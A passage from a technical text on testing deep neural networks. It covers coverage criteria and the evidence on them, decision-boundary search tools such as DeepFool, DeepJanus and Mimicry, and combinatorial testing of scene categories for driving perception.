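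Youcheng Sun and colleagues adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which DO-178C requires for the most critical aircraft software. In ordinary code, MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Sun and colleagues treat a unit in one layer as a condition and a unit in the next layer as the decision. Their sign-sign coverage requires two inputs between which the earlier unit switches on or off, the other units in its layer do not switch, and the later unit switches too.

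The two inputs don't necessarily show that the earlier unit had an effect. In the example network, the score can serve as the later unit. Between (0.5, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.5), unit 1 switches on, units 2 and 3 stay on, and the score rises from −0.35 to 0.15, so this pair satisfies the criterion for unit 1. Without unit 1, the score would still have risen to 0.05, because the outputs of units 2 and 3 also changed. Conditions in code are only true or false, so holding them fixed leaves nothing else to vary, whereas units that stay on can still change their output.

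Sign-sign coverage also takes a lot of computation, since two neighbouring layers of 1,000 units have a million pairs. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) left the MC/DC criteria out of its main experiments for this reason.

### Coverage and failures

Adding images to a test set can raise coverage even if the images are not adversarial. In early experiments, researchers added adversarial examples to a test set, saw coverage rise, and concluded that coverage was related to finding failures. Chen and colleagues showed the effect of the extra images using a network for CIFAR-10 photographs. With 5,000 ordinary test images, *k*-multisection coverage was 58.5 per cent. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.8 per cent, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5 per cent.

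In their main experiment, they used nine combinations of network and data set, for handwritten digits, photographs, steering and spoken words. For each method of making adversarial examples, they created 500 test sets, all the same size, each with a random mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. They then calculated the rank correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs, and between coverage and the share of inputs the network got wrong. A correlation of 1 means that a higher share always goes with higher coverage.

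In the 29 cases with adversarial inputs, *k*-multisection coverage had a correlation of at least 0.4 only once, and a negative correlation 13 times. On one steering network the correlation was −0.99. Strong neuron activation coverage did best among the five measures that count units or sections, but it reached 0.4 in only 5 cases. The results for the share of wrong answers were similar, as expected when most failures come from adversarial examples.

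Test sets with only ordinary inputs matter more to a tester who wants to know about failures in use. Across all seven measures, none of the 61 cases with such sets had a correlation of 0.4 or more, and 45 had no significant correlation. This part of the study is weaker evidence, because random sets of 1,000 ordinary images all contain about the same share of failures. A digit classifier with 98.7 per cent accuracy makes about 13 mistakes on each set, give or take four, which leaves little variation for coverage to correlate with.

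*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 empirical studies published between 2019 and 2025. In the earliest, Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the rate of misclassified ordinary inputs. They attributed the apparent success of high-coverage tests to the adversarial search that produced them. In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests to increase neuron coverage and found that this could make the images less natural and the network's answers less evenly spread over the categories. Other studies found only weak links between coverage and either robustness or fairness. In comparisons of test generators, methods that follow the slope of the network's error found more failures than coverage-guided ones.

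Testers could also use coverage to decide which unlabelled images a person should label first. In 2022, Weiss and colleagues compared coverage measures for this purpose with DeepGini, which needs only the probabilities that the network assigns to its answers. DeepGini scores each image as 1 − Σ*p*² and puts those with high scores first. An image scores 0.5 if the network splits its probability equally between two categories, and 0.18 if it gives 90 per cent to one and 10 per cent to the other. DeepGini performed better overall. In 2024, Wang and colleagues got a different result when they compared both kinds of measure with a newer type of coverage that depends on the training data.

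### Replies from supporters of coverage

That newer type is surprise coverage, and its supporters accept much of the criticism of neuron coverage. It gives each test image a surprise score based on how much a layer's outputs for that image differ from its outputs for training images. The tester divides the range of scores into sections and counts how many the tests reach. A high score means that the training images offer little evidence about the input, which is a more direct reason to expect failures than an inactive unit.

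Chen and colleagues tested two versions. The better one, which estimates how likely the layer's outputs are, had correlations of at least 0.4 with the share of adversarial inputs on five of the nine combinations, including 0.91 on digits. But its results depended heavily on the upper limit the tester sets for surprise, which is meant to exclude irrelevant images, such as a picture of an apple in a test of traffic signs. Chen and colleagues had no rule for choosing this limit. When they lowered it to cut off the most surprising tenth of the inputs, the correlation for one type of adversarial example fell from 0.91 to 0.08 on digits and from 0.71 to −0.86 on a CIFAR-10 network. A tester who can't choose the limit reliably can't tell whether higher coverage indicates more adversarial inputs or fewer.

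Another reply is that coverage measures the variety of a test set, whether or not the set contains failures. Guo and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Yan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, that offer some support for this. Neuron coverage and *k*-multisection coverage rose as the test sets included more categories, especially when the sets started with few. But counting the categories directly is simpler if the images have labels. The measures that responded to variety also tended to be poor at detecting failures. Surprise coverage was better at detecting failures but hardly responded to variety.

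In 2023, Yuan and colleagues criticized the older criteria for treating each unit separately. They listed eight requirements for a better one, including that it should use knowledge from training and that a tester should be able to update it as new tests arrive without starting again. Their own criterion is based on how the outputs of a whole layer spread and vary together, so it can distinguish two test sets that activate the same units in different combinations.

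Neuron coverage still has a modest use despite these results. If a unit stays off in every test, its incoming weights could be changed to any others that keep it off without affecting a test result. Low coverage therefore shows that the tests leave parts of the network unexamined, just as unexecuted lines show this for a program. The tester may be unable to fix this, though, because there may be no valid input that activates the unit.

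Guo and colleagues want to make coverage-guided testing more useful in practice, but they call its potential as a basis for quality assurance an open question. Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers. Of the 89 papers they reviewed, 50 used LeNet, a digit recogniser from the 1990s, and far fewer used transformers. Today's large language models mostly use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so they don't have exact linear regions, and testers measuring their coverage have to choose a threshold above which a neuron counts as "on".

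## Decision boundaries as boundary values

The tester of the braking function tries 29 and 30 km/h because the specification puts a boundary between them. No specification defines the boundary between images of pedestrians and images of cyclists, but an image classifier still has one, because its highest score must switch from one category to the other somewhere. The inputs where this happens form the classifier's decision boundary, and several research groups have built tools that search for images close to it.

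### Specified, learned and disputed boundaries

Suppose a developer's labelling rules count a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and a person riding one as a cyclist. The specified boundary is the boundary between the two categories under these rules. The learned boundary is where the network's scores for the two categories are equal, and after training it may lie elsewhere, for example between people with and without a bicycle. Some images, such as one of a distant figure with one foot on a pedal, fall in a disputed region, where people who know the rules still disagree on the label.

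An image near the learned boundary is evidence of a fault only if people agree on its label. The network is wrong if it switches to "cyclist" while everyone still sees someone pushing a bicycle, but where people disagree about the label, neither answer is clearly wrong. The braking function has no such disputed region, since every speed is either below 30 or not.

### Boundary value exploration

Ordinary programs can also lack a usable specification. Dobslaw, de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020), in *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis*, distinguish expected boundaries, which come from the specification or the tester's analysis, from actual boundaries, which come from the code. Boundary value testing checks whether the two match. Boundary value exploration searches a running program for likely actual boundaries, so that a person can decide whether they are where they should be.

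The search relies on the program derivative, which Feldt and Dobslaw had proposed earlier. For a program *P* and two inputs, it divides the change in output by the change in input:

$$\frac{d_{\text{output}}\big(P(x_1),P(x_2)\big)}{d_{\text{input}}(x_1,x_2)}$$

Pairs of inputs with a high derivative mark a boundary. In the braking function, a tester can set the distance between two commands to 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. With the mistyped comparison, the derivative is 1 for speeds 30 and 31, ½ for 29 and 31, and 0 for 29 and 30. Checking all 65,535 pairs of neighbouring speeds reveals boundaries between −1 and 0, 30 and 31, and 250 and 251. This search needs no oracle, but a tester needs the specification to know that the middle boundary should lie between 29 and 30.

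Dobslaw and colleagues tried the approach on the date library of the programming language Julia. A built-in function gives the latest possible date as 31 December of the year 252,522,163,911,149, yet Julia accepted the following day too. When they raised the year by one and kept the month and day, Julia returned a date on the 28th instead of the 31st, without an error. An impossible month or day did cause an error. They note that the developers may have had practical reasons for this behavior, such as speed, so a person still has to decide whether the code or the expectation is wrong.

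Finding a point on a classifier's decision boundary is just as easy. A tester can take one photograph that the network labels "pedestrian" and one that it labels "cyclist", compute the image halfway between them, and keep whichever half of the path still has different labels at its ends. Repeating this twenty times shrinks the gap to about a millionth of its original length. But the resulting image is a blend of two photographs, which a car's camera would never record.

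### Distance to the boundary

It is more useful to know how far a given photograph lies from the boundary. In a linear classifier, each category *i* has the score *f*ᵢ(*x*) = *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is its list of weights. The gap between two scores shrinks fastest in the direction in which their weights differ, so the straight-line distance from *x* to the boundary between categories 1 and 2 is

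$$d=\frac{|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|}{\|w_1-w_2\|_2}$$

The earlier three-unit network follows such a formula within each activation region. It outputs "yes" when its score *s* is above 0, so "no" can count as a category with a constant score of 0. At the input (0.6, 0.5), all three units are on and *s* = −*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 1.25 = 0.15. The weights (−1, 4) have length √17, about 4.12, so the boundary is 0.15/4.12 ≈ 0.036 away, at (0.609, 0.465). This distance is exact because the edges of the activation region are at least 0.07 from the input.

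From (0.5, 0.9), the formula is no longer exact. Units 1 and 3 are on, the score is 1.05, and the formula gives a distance of 0.47. Moving that far leads to (0.29, 0.48), where only unit 3 is on and the answer is still "yes". DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, repeats the calculation from each new point until the answer changes. Here the second step reaches (0.29, 0.25), where the answer is "no". With more than two categories, each step moves toward the boundary that appears closest.

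DeepFool's final point is 0.68 from the starting point, but the nearest point on the boundary is 0.45 away. DeepFool's result is therefore an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, while the certified radius computed from a score margin and a Lipschitz constant is a lower limit.

A photograph is usually a tiny distance in pixel space from the nearest decision boundary, and the image at the boundary looks unchanged. Such adversarial examples help assess local robustness, but they provide little evidence about whether a network can tell pushing a bicycle from riding one. The tools below instead change what the image shows.

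### Evolving pairs with DeepJanus

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) defines a system's frontier of behaviours as the inputs at which it starts to misbehave. Their tool, DeepJanus, represents this frontier with pairs of inputs. The inputs in each pair are similar but make the system behave differently, and the pairs are far from one another.

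For a handwritten digit, DeepJanus converts the pixels into curves defined by control points, then moves some of these points slightly and redraws the digit. An evolutionary search repeats this over many generations, favouring pairs that differ from those already found and whose members are close together but on opposite sides of the frontier.

Riccio and Tonella also consider whether the frontier lies among valid inputs, meaning inputs that could occur in use and have a known correct result. If every input on the frontier is invalid, the system passes. They tested a component that keeps a simulated car in its lane, with the shape of the road as the input. A well-trained version's frontier consisted almost entirely of unrealistic roads, while a poorly trained version's frontier included many valid ones.

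Riccio and Tonella found that DeepJanus described the frontier more effectively than DLFuzz, a tool that adds noise to images to cause wrong answers. The result is modest because DLFuzz was not designed to describe a frontier. DeepJanus also needs a handmade model of the input, such as the curves of a digit, and nobody has a comparable model for ordinary photographs.

### Mapping failures with DeepHyperion

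A list of pairs doesn't show which properties of the inputs cause failures. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021) therefore arranges the worst inputs it finds on a map of interpretable features. For digits, the axes could be slant and stroke thickness. If each is divided into ten ranges, the map has 100 cells.

The search starts by placing each of an initial set of inputs in the map cell that matches its features. It then repeatedly picks a random input from the map, alters it, runs the system on the altered input and finds the matching cell. The altered input enters the map if that cell is empty or if the system performs worse on it than on the cell's current input. For example, a thin, slanted 7 that the network barely classifies correctly is replaced by another thin, slanted 7 that the network misclassifies as a 1. The finished map shows the worst input found for each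 combination of slant and thickness.

This algorithm, MAP-Elites, comes from Mouret and Clune, who point out in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) that it can't add types of cells that were not in the original feature space. If the network fails on digits with a gap in the stroke, and no axis measures gaps, these failures will be scattered over the map and the map won't show their cause. A cell without a failure isn't necessarily safe, because the search may have missed one. One failure in a cell doesn't show how common failures are there.

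### Mixing two images with Mimicry

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif et al., 2025) replaces the handmade model with StyleGAN, a generative network that produces images from codes in a latent space with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. In StyleGAN2, the first three layers of the code control overall shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones mostly control colour.

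Their tool, Mimicry, works as follows:

1. It draws a random code *w*₀ for a chosen category, such as the digit 5, and generates the image. If the classifier already gets this image wrong, Mimicry draws another code.
2. It takes the classifier's second most likely category, perhaps 6, as the target and draws a code *w*_g for it.
3. It mixes the codes layer by layer, using *w*′ = κ*w*₀ + (1 − κ)*w*_g, where each layer has its own weight κ between 0 and 1.
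4. An evolutionary search adjusts these weights until the classifier gives both categories nearly equal probability, while also favouring combinations of weights that it hasn't tried.

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two probabilities, the search minimises |*p*₁ − *p*₂|/(*p*₁ + *p*₂). Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 give 0.89, and 0.48 and 0.47 give 0.01. Closeness to the boundary is measured on the classifier's output, so the image may have changed a great deal during the search.

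Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with DeepJanus and Sinvad, an older tool that randomly alters the codes of a different kind of generative network. They tested one type of classifier, WideResNet-50-2, on five image datasets. Each tool produced ten boundary images for each of ten categories, using up to 15,000 predictions per image. DeepJanus could not run on the two datasets of photographs.

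Mimicry's images had the most evenly balanced probabilities on every dataset, although its lead over Sinvad on handwritten digits was too small to be statistically significant. It also stayed at the intended boundary more often than Sinvad. On ImageNet, the original category was no longer in the classifier's top two for 7 per cent of Mimicry's images and 59 per cent of Sinvad's. But Mimicry took about 80 seconds per small image, compared with less than five for Sinvad.

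About 20 people per set then selected every category they recognised in the images. The table shows how often they recognised at least one of the set's categories, which Weißl and colleagues call validity, and how often they recognised the original category.

| Images | Mimicry: any | Mimicry: original | Sinvad: any | Sinvad: original | DeepJanus: any | DeepJanus: original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
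| Handwritten digits | 96.5% | 46.0% | 79.0% | 36.0% | 83.0% | 69.0% |
| Clothing | 94.4% | 41.7% | 75.7% | 27.2% | 81.6% | 26.6% |
| House numbers | 86.5% | 24.0% | 67.3% | 13.4% | 79.0% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 80.3% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 25.5% | – | – |
| ImageNet photographs | 71.1% | 18.8% | 70.7% | 24.3% | – | – |

Each percentage comes from only ten images, so small differences mean little. People recognised a category in 59 to 83 per cent of cases, which doesn't support the claim by Weißl and colleagues that the older tools produce mainly corrupted or invalid images.

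Validity in this sense doesn't make an image a usable test. For Mimicry's handwritten digits, people chose the original digit 46 per cent of the time and the target digit 42 per cent. They were about as divided as the classifier, so the learned boundary seems to run through digits that people also find ambiguous, where it does no harm. For DeepJanus, the shares were 69 and 9 per cent. Its digits are better evidence of faults, because most people still saw the original digit where the classifier's output was about to change. On ImageNet, people recognised some category in 71 per cent of Mimicry's images but chose the original or the target in only 25 per cent, so most of these images didn't look like a mixture of the two.

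### Truncation, diffusion models and latent anchors

Three papers from 2026 try to keep the generated images recognisable. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, pull each StyleGAN code towards the average code *w̄*:

$$w'=\bar w+\psi\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0<\psi\le 1$$

Truncation multiplies the distance between each number in the code and its average by ψ, which makes images more typical but less varied. If a number is 3 and its average is 1, ψ = 0.6 changes it to 2.2. One search then mixes in the code of a rival category and uses repeated halving to find the smallest share that changes the classifier's answer. A simpler search lowers ψ from 1 in steps until the answer changes.

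Two assessors checked whether each image was still a valid example of its original category, which is stricter than checking whether it shows any category. If the image is still valid, the changed answer is a failure. In the mixing search, the number of valid handwritten digits rose from 11 of 25 without truncation to 20 at ψ = 0.6, then fell to 17 at ψ = 0.5. For CIFAR-10 photographs, it rose only from 13 to 17 at ψ = 0.6, which could be chance. Merabishvili and colleagues also tried choosing ψ separately for each code. On digits, this took about 11 starting codes per valid image, compared with 23 at a fixed ψ of 0.6.

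Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, can generate more realistic photographs. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, a tool built on these models. HyNeA generates an image, such as one of a hen, and attaches a trainable copy of part of the diffusion model. It adjusts the copy's weights until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer, while a penalty keeps the pixels close to those of the first image. HyNeA therefore searches for failures, whereas Mimicry searches for inputs on which the classifier is balanced between classes. HyNeA also needs access to the classifier's internal calculations, which Mimicry doesn't.

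On ten ImageNet categories, HyNeA changed the answer for every image on three classifiers, with an average of 17 to 25 predictions per image. People judged that 78.7 per cent of its images still showed the original object, compared with 46.3 per cent for GIFTbench, another diffusion-based tool, and 28.7 per cent for Mimicry. The Mimicry figure comes from a version with HyNeA's objectives, so it doesn't describe the boundary images in the table. Only 20 people gave usable answers, and their agreement was only fair, at 0.336 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

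HyNeA also made an object detector miss objects in every generated road scene. But Weissl and colleagues asked people to judge only the ImageNet images, so people did not check whether the objects in the road scenes were still recognisable.

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents LATTE, a tool that generates test images without a search. LATTE converts a correctly classified image into a latent code and selects many images from other categories as anchors. For each anchor, it moves the code three-tenths of the way towards the anchor's code, replaces the result with the nearest entries from a learned list of codes, and converts it back into an image. In the most direct comparison with other tools, which used six classifiers and 100 starting images for each, LATTE found at least one changed answer for every starting image.

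Duan and colleagues count any changed answer as a failure, though they acknowledge that it need not be an error. Instead of human judges, they used another neural network to measure how much the new images differed from the originals, and LATTE's differed less than Mimicry's or Sinvad's. Since LATTE compares the new answer with the answer for the original image, it also counts cases where merely converting the image into a code and back changed the answer.

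### Why faults need not gather at the learned boundary

Six tests check all three edges of the braking function, but the decision boundary of a classifier for 224 by 224 colour images is a surface with 150,527 dimensions. Within one activation region of a ReLU network the boundary is flat, but locating even one flat piece takes 150,528 points. Mimicry produced 100 images on or near the boundary for each set, and a tester can't infer from them where the boundary runs between them. The images therefore don't cover the boundary the way tests at 29 and 30 cover an edge of the braking function.

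White and Cohen's domain testing relies on programmers making mistakes when they write comparisons, but a network learns its boundaries from training data. If the training photographs contained no wheelchair users, the network might confidently miss all of them. These failures could lie far from any point where the network's scores are equal, so a search along the boundary between pedestrians and cyclists wouldn't find them.

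Mistakes are often more common among ordinary images with nearly equal scores, which is why DeepGini, described earlier, is useful for choosing images to label. But a search can push almost any image to the boundary, even one the network handles well. LATTE did so with every starting image, including those for a digit classifier with 99 per cent accuracy. Any classifier that gives more than one answer has a boundary, so finding it doesn't show that the network is faulty.

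Developers can still learn from examples that people agree on but the network labels differently. If the network labels a series of people pushing bicycles as cyclists, for instance, developers can add similar photographs to the training data. They can't estimate a failure rate from these examples, because the search deliberately chose unusual images.

Mimicry searches toward the category that the classifier ranks second, which for a pedestrian may be "cyclist". A car should brake for both, so the boundary between "pedestrian" and "empty road" matters more for safety. Weißl and colleagues describe a version of targeted testing in which the tester fixes the target category in advance. A tester of a braking system could use it to search the boundary with "empty road".

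## Scene categories and combinatorial testing

Any driver can tell whether a photograph shows a pedestrian at night on a wet road, but nobody can write a formula over pixel values that picks out such photographs. Testers can therefore use the language of the requirements and define test classes by properties of the scene, such as the weather, the road type, the pedestrian's clothing, or how much of the pedestrian's body a parked car hides.

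### Writing a category model

A semantic category is a human-readable property with a finite list of values. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives weather (clear, rain, fog), road type (highway, urban, rural) and time (day, dusk, night) as examples. A cell combines one value from each category, such as "rain, urban, night", so these three categories have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 cells.

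The cells partition the input domain only if every image has exactly one value in each category. The weather category above breaks this rule, because rain and fog can occur together. Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues avoid this in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* by making rain and fog separate yes-or-no categories.

Gladisch and colleagues model a child who crosses in front of a car at a junction with traffic lights. Seven categories cover the surroundings (time of day, fog, street condition, sky, rain, reflections and shadows), and three cover the person (adult or child, pose, and contrast with the background). Each category has two to five values, which makes 11,520 cells. A model can also contain constraints, which exclude impossible combinations. For illustration, the paper assumes that a wet or icy street always shows reflections, which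 removes 2,304 cells and leaves 9,216.

Developers of driving systems usually take their categories from the operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is meant to work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) lists environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions among these conditions, and notes that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) refers to two taxonomies, ISO 34503 and the British PAS 1883. The CV-HAZOP checklist covers visual difficulties, and *test data for dependable computer vision applications* describes it as the result of a risk analysis with over 1,000 entries.

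These lists don't define the boundaries between values. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement* notes that ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on AI safety in road vehicles, leaves such boundaries to more specific standards or to expert judgement. The braking function's specification set the boundary at 30 km/h, but the tester has to decide when dusk becomes night.

### Covering every pair

Nobody wants to stage 9,216 street scenes. Combinatorial testing requires only that the tests include every combination of values for any *t* categories, where *t* is a small number such as 2. A set of tests that achieves this is a covering array. The following one has *t* = 2 and four categories with two values each:

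| Test | Time | Road | Pedestrian | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | night | wet | child | yes |
| 2 | day | dry | adult | yes |
| 3 | day | dry | child | no |
| 4 | day | wet | adult | no |
| 5 | night | dry | adult | no |

In any two columns, all four combinations of values appear at least once. For example, time and road are night and wet in test 1, day and dry in tests 2 and 3, day and wet in test 4, and night and dry in test 5. Covering every cell would take 16 tests instead of five.

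The corresponding measure for any test set is

$$t\text{-way coverage}=\frac{\text{number of }t\text{-way value combinations in at least one test}}{\text{number of possible }t\text{-way value combinations}}$$

Four categories form six pairs with four combinations each, or 24 in total. The five tests cover them all, but without test 1 coverage would fall to 18/24, or 75 per cent. Their three-way coverage is only 20/32, or 62.5 per cent. For example, no test shows an adult at night on a wet road.

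For the junction model, Gladisch and colleagues generated covering arrays with a free tool called PICT:

| Categories combined (*t*) | Combinations to cover | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 21 |
| 3 | 2,217 | 73 |
| 4 | 9,866 | 210 |
| 6 | 60,704 | 1,224 |
| all 10 | 9,216 | 9,216 |

The array for pairs is close to the minimum size, because street condition has five values and time of day has four, and these two categories alone require 20 tests. DeepCT applies the same measure to the units of a network, and Dola, McDaniel and colleagues apply it to latent codes in *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*. Categories for moving traffic belong to scenario testing, which a later section covers.

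### The evidence from ordinary software

Covering pairs makes sense if failures rarely depend on more than two conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) checked this with recalls of medical devices that contained software. Only 109 of the 342 recalls gave enough detail to determine how many conditions were needed to trigger the failure. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97 per cent of these 109 flaws, and the other three needed three or four conditions. The excluded recalls may bias this result, because failures that need many conditions are harder to reproduce and describe.

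Other programs have more complex failures. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* attributes about 40 per cent of a web server's failures to a single value, another 30 per cent to two parameters, and almost 90 per cent in total to three or fewer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, has found no failure with more than six interacting factors in thousands of reports, according to NIST's *Our Research Program*. It calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore calls testing all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but only "within reason". An older NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the data "certainly not conclusive".

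Combinatorial testing can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, gives the example of a system with 34 on/off switches, which has 17 billion possible settings. Only 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches, and 522 cover every combination for any six.

Tutorial slides from SBA Research (2019), a security research centre in Vienna, offer an explanation for the interaction rule. Researchers counted the conditions in 7,685 expressions from "if" and "while" statements in aircraft software. The number of conditions per expression was distributed similarly to the number of factors per failure in untested software. Programmers seldom write a branch that depends on seven conditions, so few failures involve seven factors. A neural network has no such statements, and nothing in its design limits how many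 properties of a scene can contribute to a mistake.

The rule also relies on the uniformity hypothesis. NIST's example of a two-way fault is a program that fails when "altitude = 0 AND volume < 2.2". Any test with such values exposes the fault, whatever the other settings are. Suppose instead that a network misses one pedestrian in ten at night on wet roads. The five-test array contains only one image of this kind, so it has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the problem. The tester would need 29 such images to raise this to 95 per cent.

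### Believed equivalence

Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, treat a cell as an equivalence class only until an image shows otherwise. Let *c*(*x*) be the list of an image's category values and *E*(*x*) the result of evaluating the network's answer, for example "right" or "wrong". The network demonstrates believed equivalence on a test set *T* if

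$$\forall x_1,x_2\in T:\quad c(x_1)=c(x_2)\ \Rightarrow\ E(x_1)=E(x_2)$$

This is a uniformity condition that applies only to the images in *T*. If *T* has at most one image per cell, every network satisfies it, even one that is wrong about every image.

Cheng and Yan prove two lemmas about the number of tests. If there are *m* categories with at least *S* values each, a test set that reaches every cell needs at least *S*^*m* images. They note that a model can easily have 50 categories. With two values each, it has 2⁵⁰ cells, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. For *t*-way coverage, when no category has more than *S* values, the smallest sufficient number of tests is at most

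$$\binom{m}{t}S^{t}$$

Fifty two-valued categories form 1,225 pairs with four combinations each, so 4,900 images are enough for pairwise coverage.

A new image may then get a different result from earlier images in its cell. Cheng and Yan give the example of a white truck that a network overlooks in heavy snow. If the network is at fault, the developers should change it. If the class was too coarse, the tester can refine the model in either of two ways:

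- **Cut:** the tester splits an existing value, for example "vehicle ahead" into "white vehicle ahead" and "other vehicle ahead". The cut works only if the new image ends up in a different cell from the images it disagrees with.
- **Expansion:** the tester adds a category, such as snow with the values yes and no. Formally, all earlier images get one value and the new image gets the other, so this always restores believed equivalence.

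Expansion can't fail, so it resembles Hamlet and Taylor's archer, who paints the target around the arrow. It also doesn't help the network detect the truck, so the network still needs fixing after the classes are refined.

Refinement can make complete coverage incomplete. If the tester adds a snow category to 50 existing two-valued categories, the value "yes" must appear with each of their 100 values. The truck image covers 50 of these combinations. A second snowy image could cover the rest if it had the opposite value in all 50 categories, but such a scene may not exist.

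Cheng and Yan tried refinement on a small network that computes a steering angle from six measurements, including the car's sideways speed. Each measurement was a category that began as one interval covering its whole range. The steering angles were grouped into five commands, from "strong left" to "strong right", and the program cut an interval whenever two test cases in the same cell led to different commands. After 80,000 cases, the six measurements had 41, 22, 18, 15, 16 and 3 intervals. The last 10,000 cases caused only one new cut, so the classes seem to have nearly stopped changing.

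But these intervals define 11.7 million cells, so the 80,000 cases reached at most 0.7 per cent of them. Cheng and Yan don't report how many cases fell into empty cells, where a case can't contradict anything. The intervals also depended on the order of the search. After 1,000 cases, sideways speed had 28 intervals when the program tried to cut it first but only one when it tried to cut it last.

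### Nine images for 50 categories

The bound of 4,900 allows a separate image for each combination, but every image covers 1,225 pairs of categories at once. The smallest possible number for two-valued categories has been known since the 1970s. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, quote the theorem, which Katona and the pair Kleitman and Spencer proved. *N* tests can cover all pairs of *k* two-valued categories exactly when

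$$k\le\binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2\rceil}$$

The right side is 35 for eight tests and 56 for nine, so the minimum for 50 categories is nine images.

The construction generalises the five-test table. The first image has the value "yes" in every category. Each category then gets its own set of three of the other eight images, in which its value is also "yes". There are 56 such sets. Any two categories both have the value "yes" in the first image. Their sets differ, so each contains an image that the other lacks, which gives "yes, no" and "no, yes". Together the sets contain at most six of the eight images, so at least two images give "no, no".

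A developer could therefore report 100 per cent pairwise coverage of 50 categories after testing nine pictures, which fall in nine of the 1.1 × 10¹⁵ cells. Another developer could test 4,900 pictures and report the same figure. If the pictures were random samples from the operational distribution and all passed, the first developer could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below 28 per cent, while the second could conclude that it is below 0.06 per cent. A coverage figure means little unless the report also gives the number of pictures and the list of categories.

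Nine suitable photographs would be hard to find, because each must match a prescribed list of 50 values, and many lists would describe impossible scenes. Serra and colleagues point out that finding the smallest array becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden. Random pictures cover the combinations well if the values are common. If every value were present in half of all pictures, independently of the others, 30 random pictures would miss fewer than one of the 4,900 combinations on average. Random pictures work much less well for rare values, because two independent properties that each occur in one picture in 100 occur together in only one in 10,000.

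### Gaps in road datasets

Gladisch and colleagues compared planned and random test sets for their junction model. The 21 planned tests covered all 321 pairs of values. Random sets of 21 tests missed about 28 pairs on average, and random sets of 50 missed about three. Random sets of 100 usually covered every pair. The team's eight existing scenes covered 54.5 per cent of the pairs, and 15 more tests covered the rest.

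They then examined existing photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in which people have labelled every pixel as road, car, person and so on. They turned each of its 34 labels into a category with the values "present" and "absent", and counted a label as present if it covered at least 50 pixels. This gives 2,244 pairs of values. They examined a second collection, AEV, in the same way, with 38 labels.

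| Images | Number of images | Pairwise coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 82.9% |
| AEV | 10,557 | 96.4% |

PICT covered the same 2,244 pairs with 13 tests, and the theorem gives a minimum of eight. More than 2,000 real photographs did not cover all the pairs because road scenes repeat the same combinations.

Most of the pairs missing from the Cityscapes training images are harmless gaps. Three labels, including the one for the recording car itself, have the same value in every image. If the other 31 labels vary, these three account for 195 of about 229 missing pairs. The validation images contain no tunnels, so a network's results on them provide no evidence about tunnels. The coverage figure doesn't distinguish these two kinds of gap, so a person has to read the list of missing pairs.

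None of these experiments ran a perception network. They show how to find missing data efficiently, but not whether a test set with higher coverage exposes more failures.

### Predicting combinations of changes

A category can also describe what a tester does to an image, such as blurring it. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) gives each change six levels, from 0 for no change to 5 for the most severe. Three changes make 6³ = 216 combinations, 91 of which use at most two changes. The tool measures accuracy for those 91 on many test inputs, then trains a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate accuracy for the other 125.

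If changes acted independently, multiplying the accuracies under each change would predict the accuracy under all of them together. A model that keeps 90, 80 and 70 per cent accuracy under three separate changes would then keep 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent, under all three. The forest is meant to handle changes that make each other worse or partly cancel out.

Arif and colleagues tested the tool on handwritten digits, small photographs, objects in road scenes, traffic signs and pairs of written questions. More than 90 per cent of the 216 predictions were within 0.1 of the measured accuracy, but the forest had been trained on 91 of those combinations. In a harder check, on only the 27 combinations where all three changes had level 3 or higher, the average was off by up to 0.109. A predicted failure rate of 10 per cent could therefore be about 21 per cent, which would matter a great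 deal for a car. The method needed 60 to 80 per cent fewer model runs.

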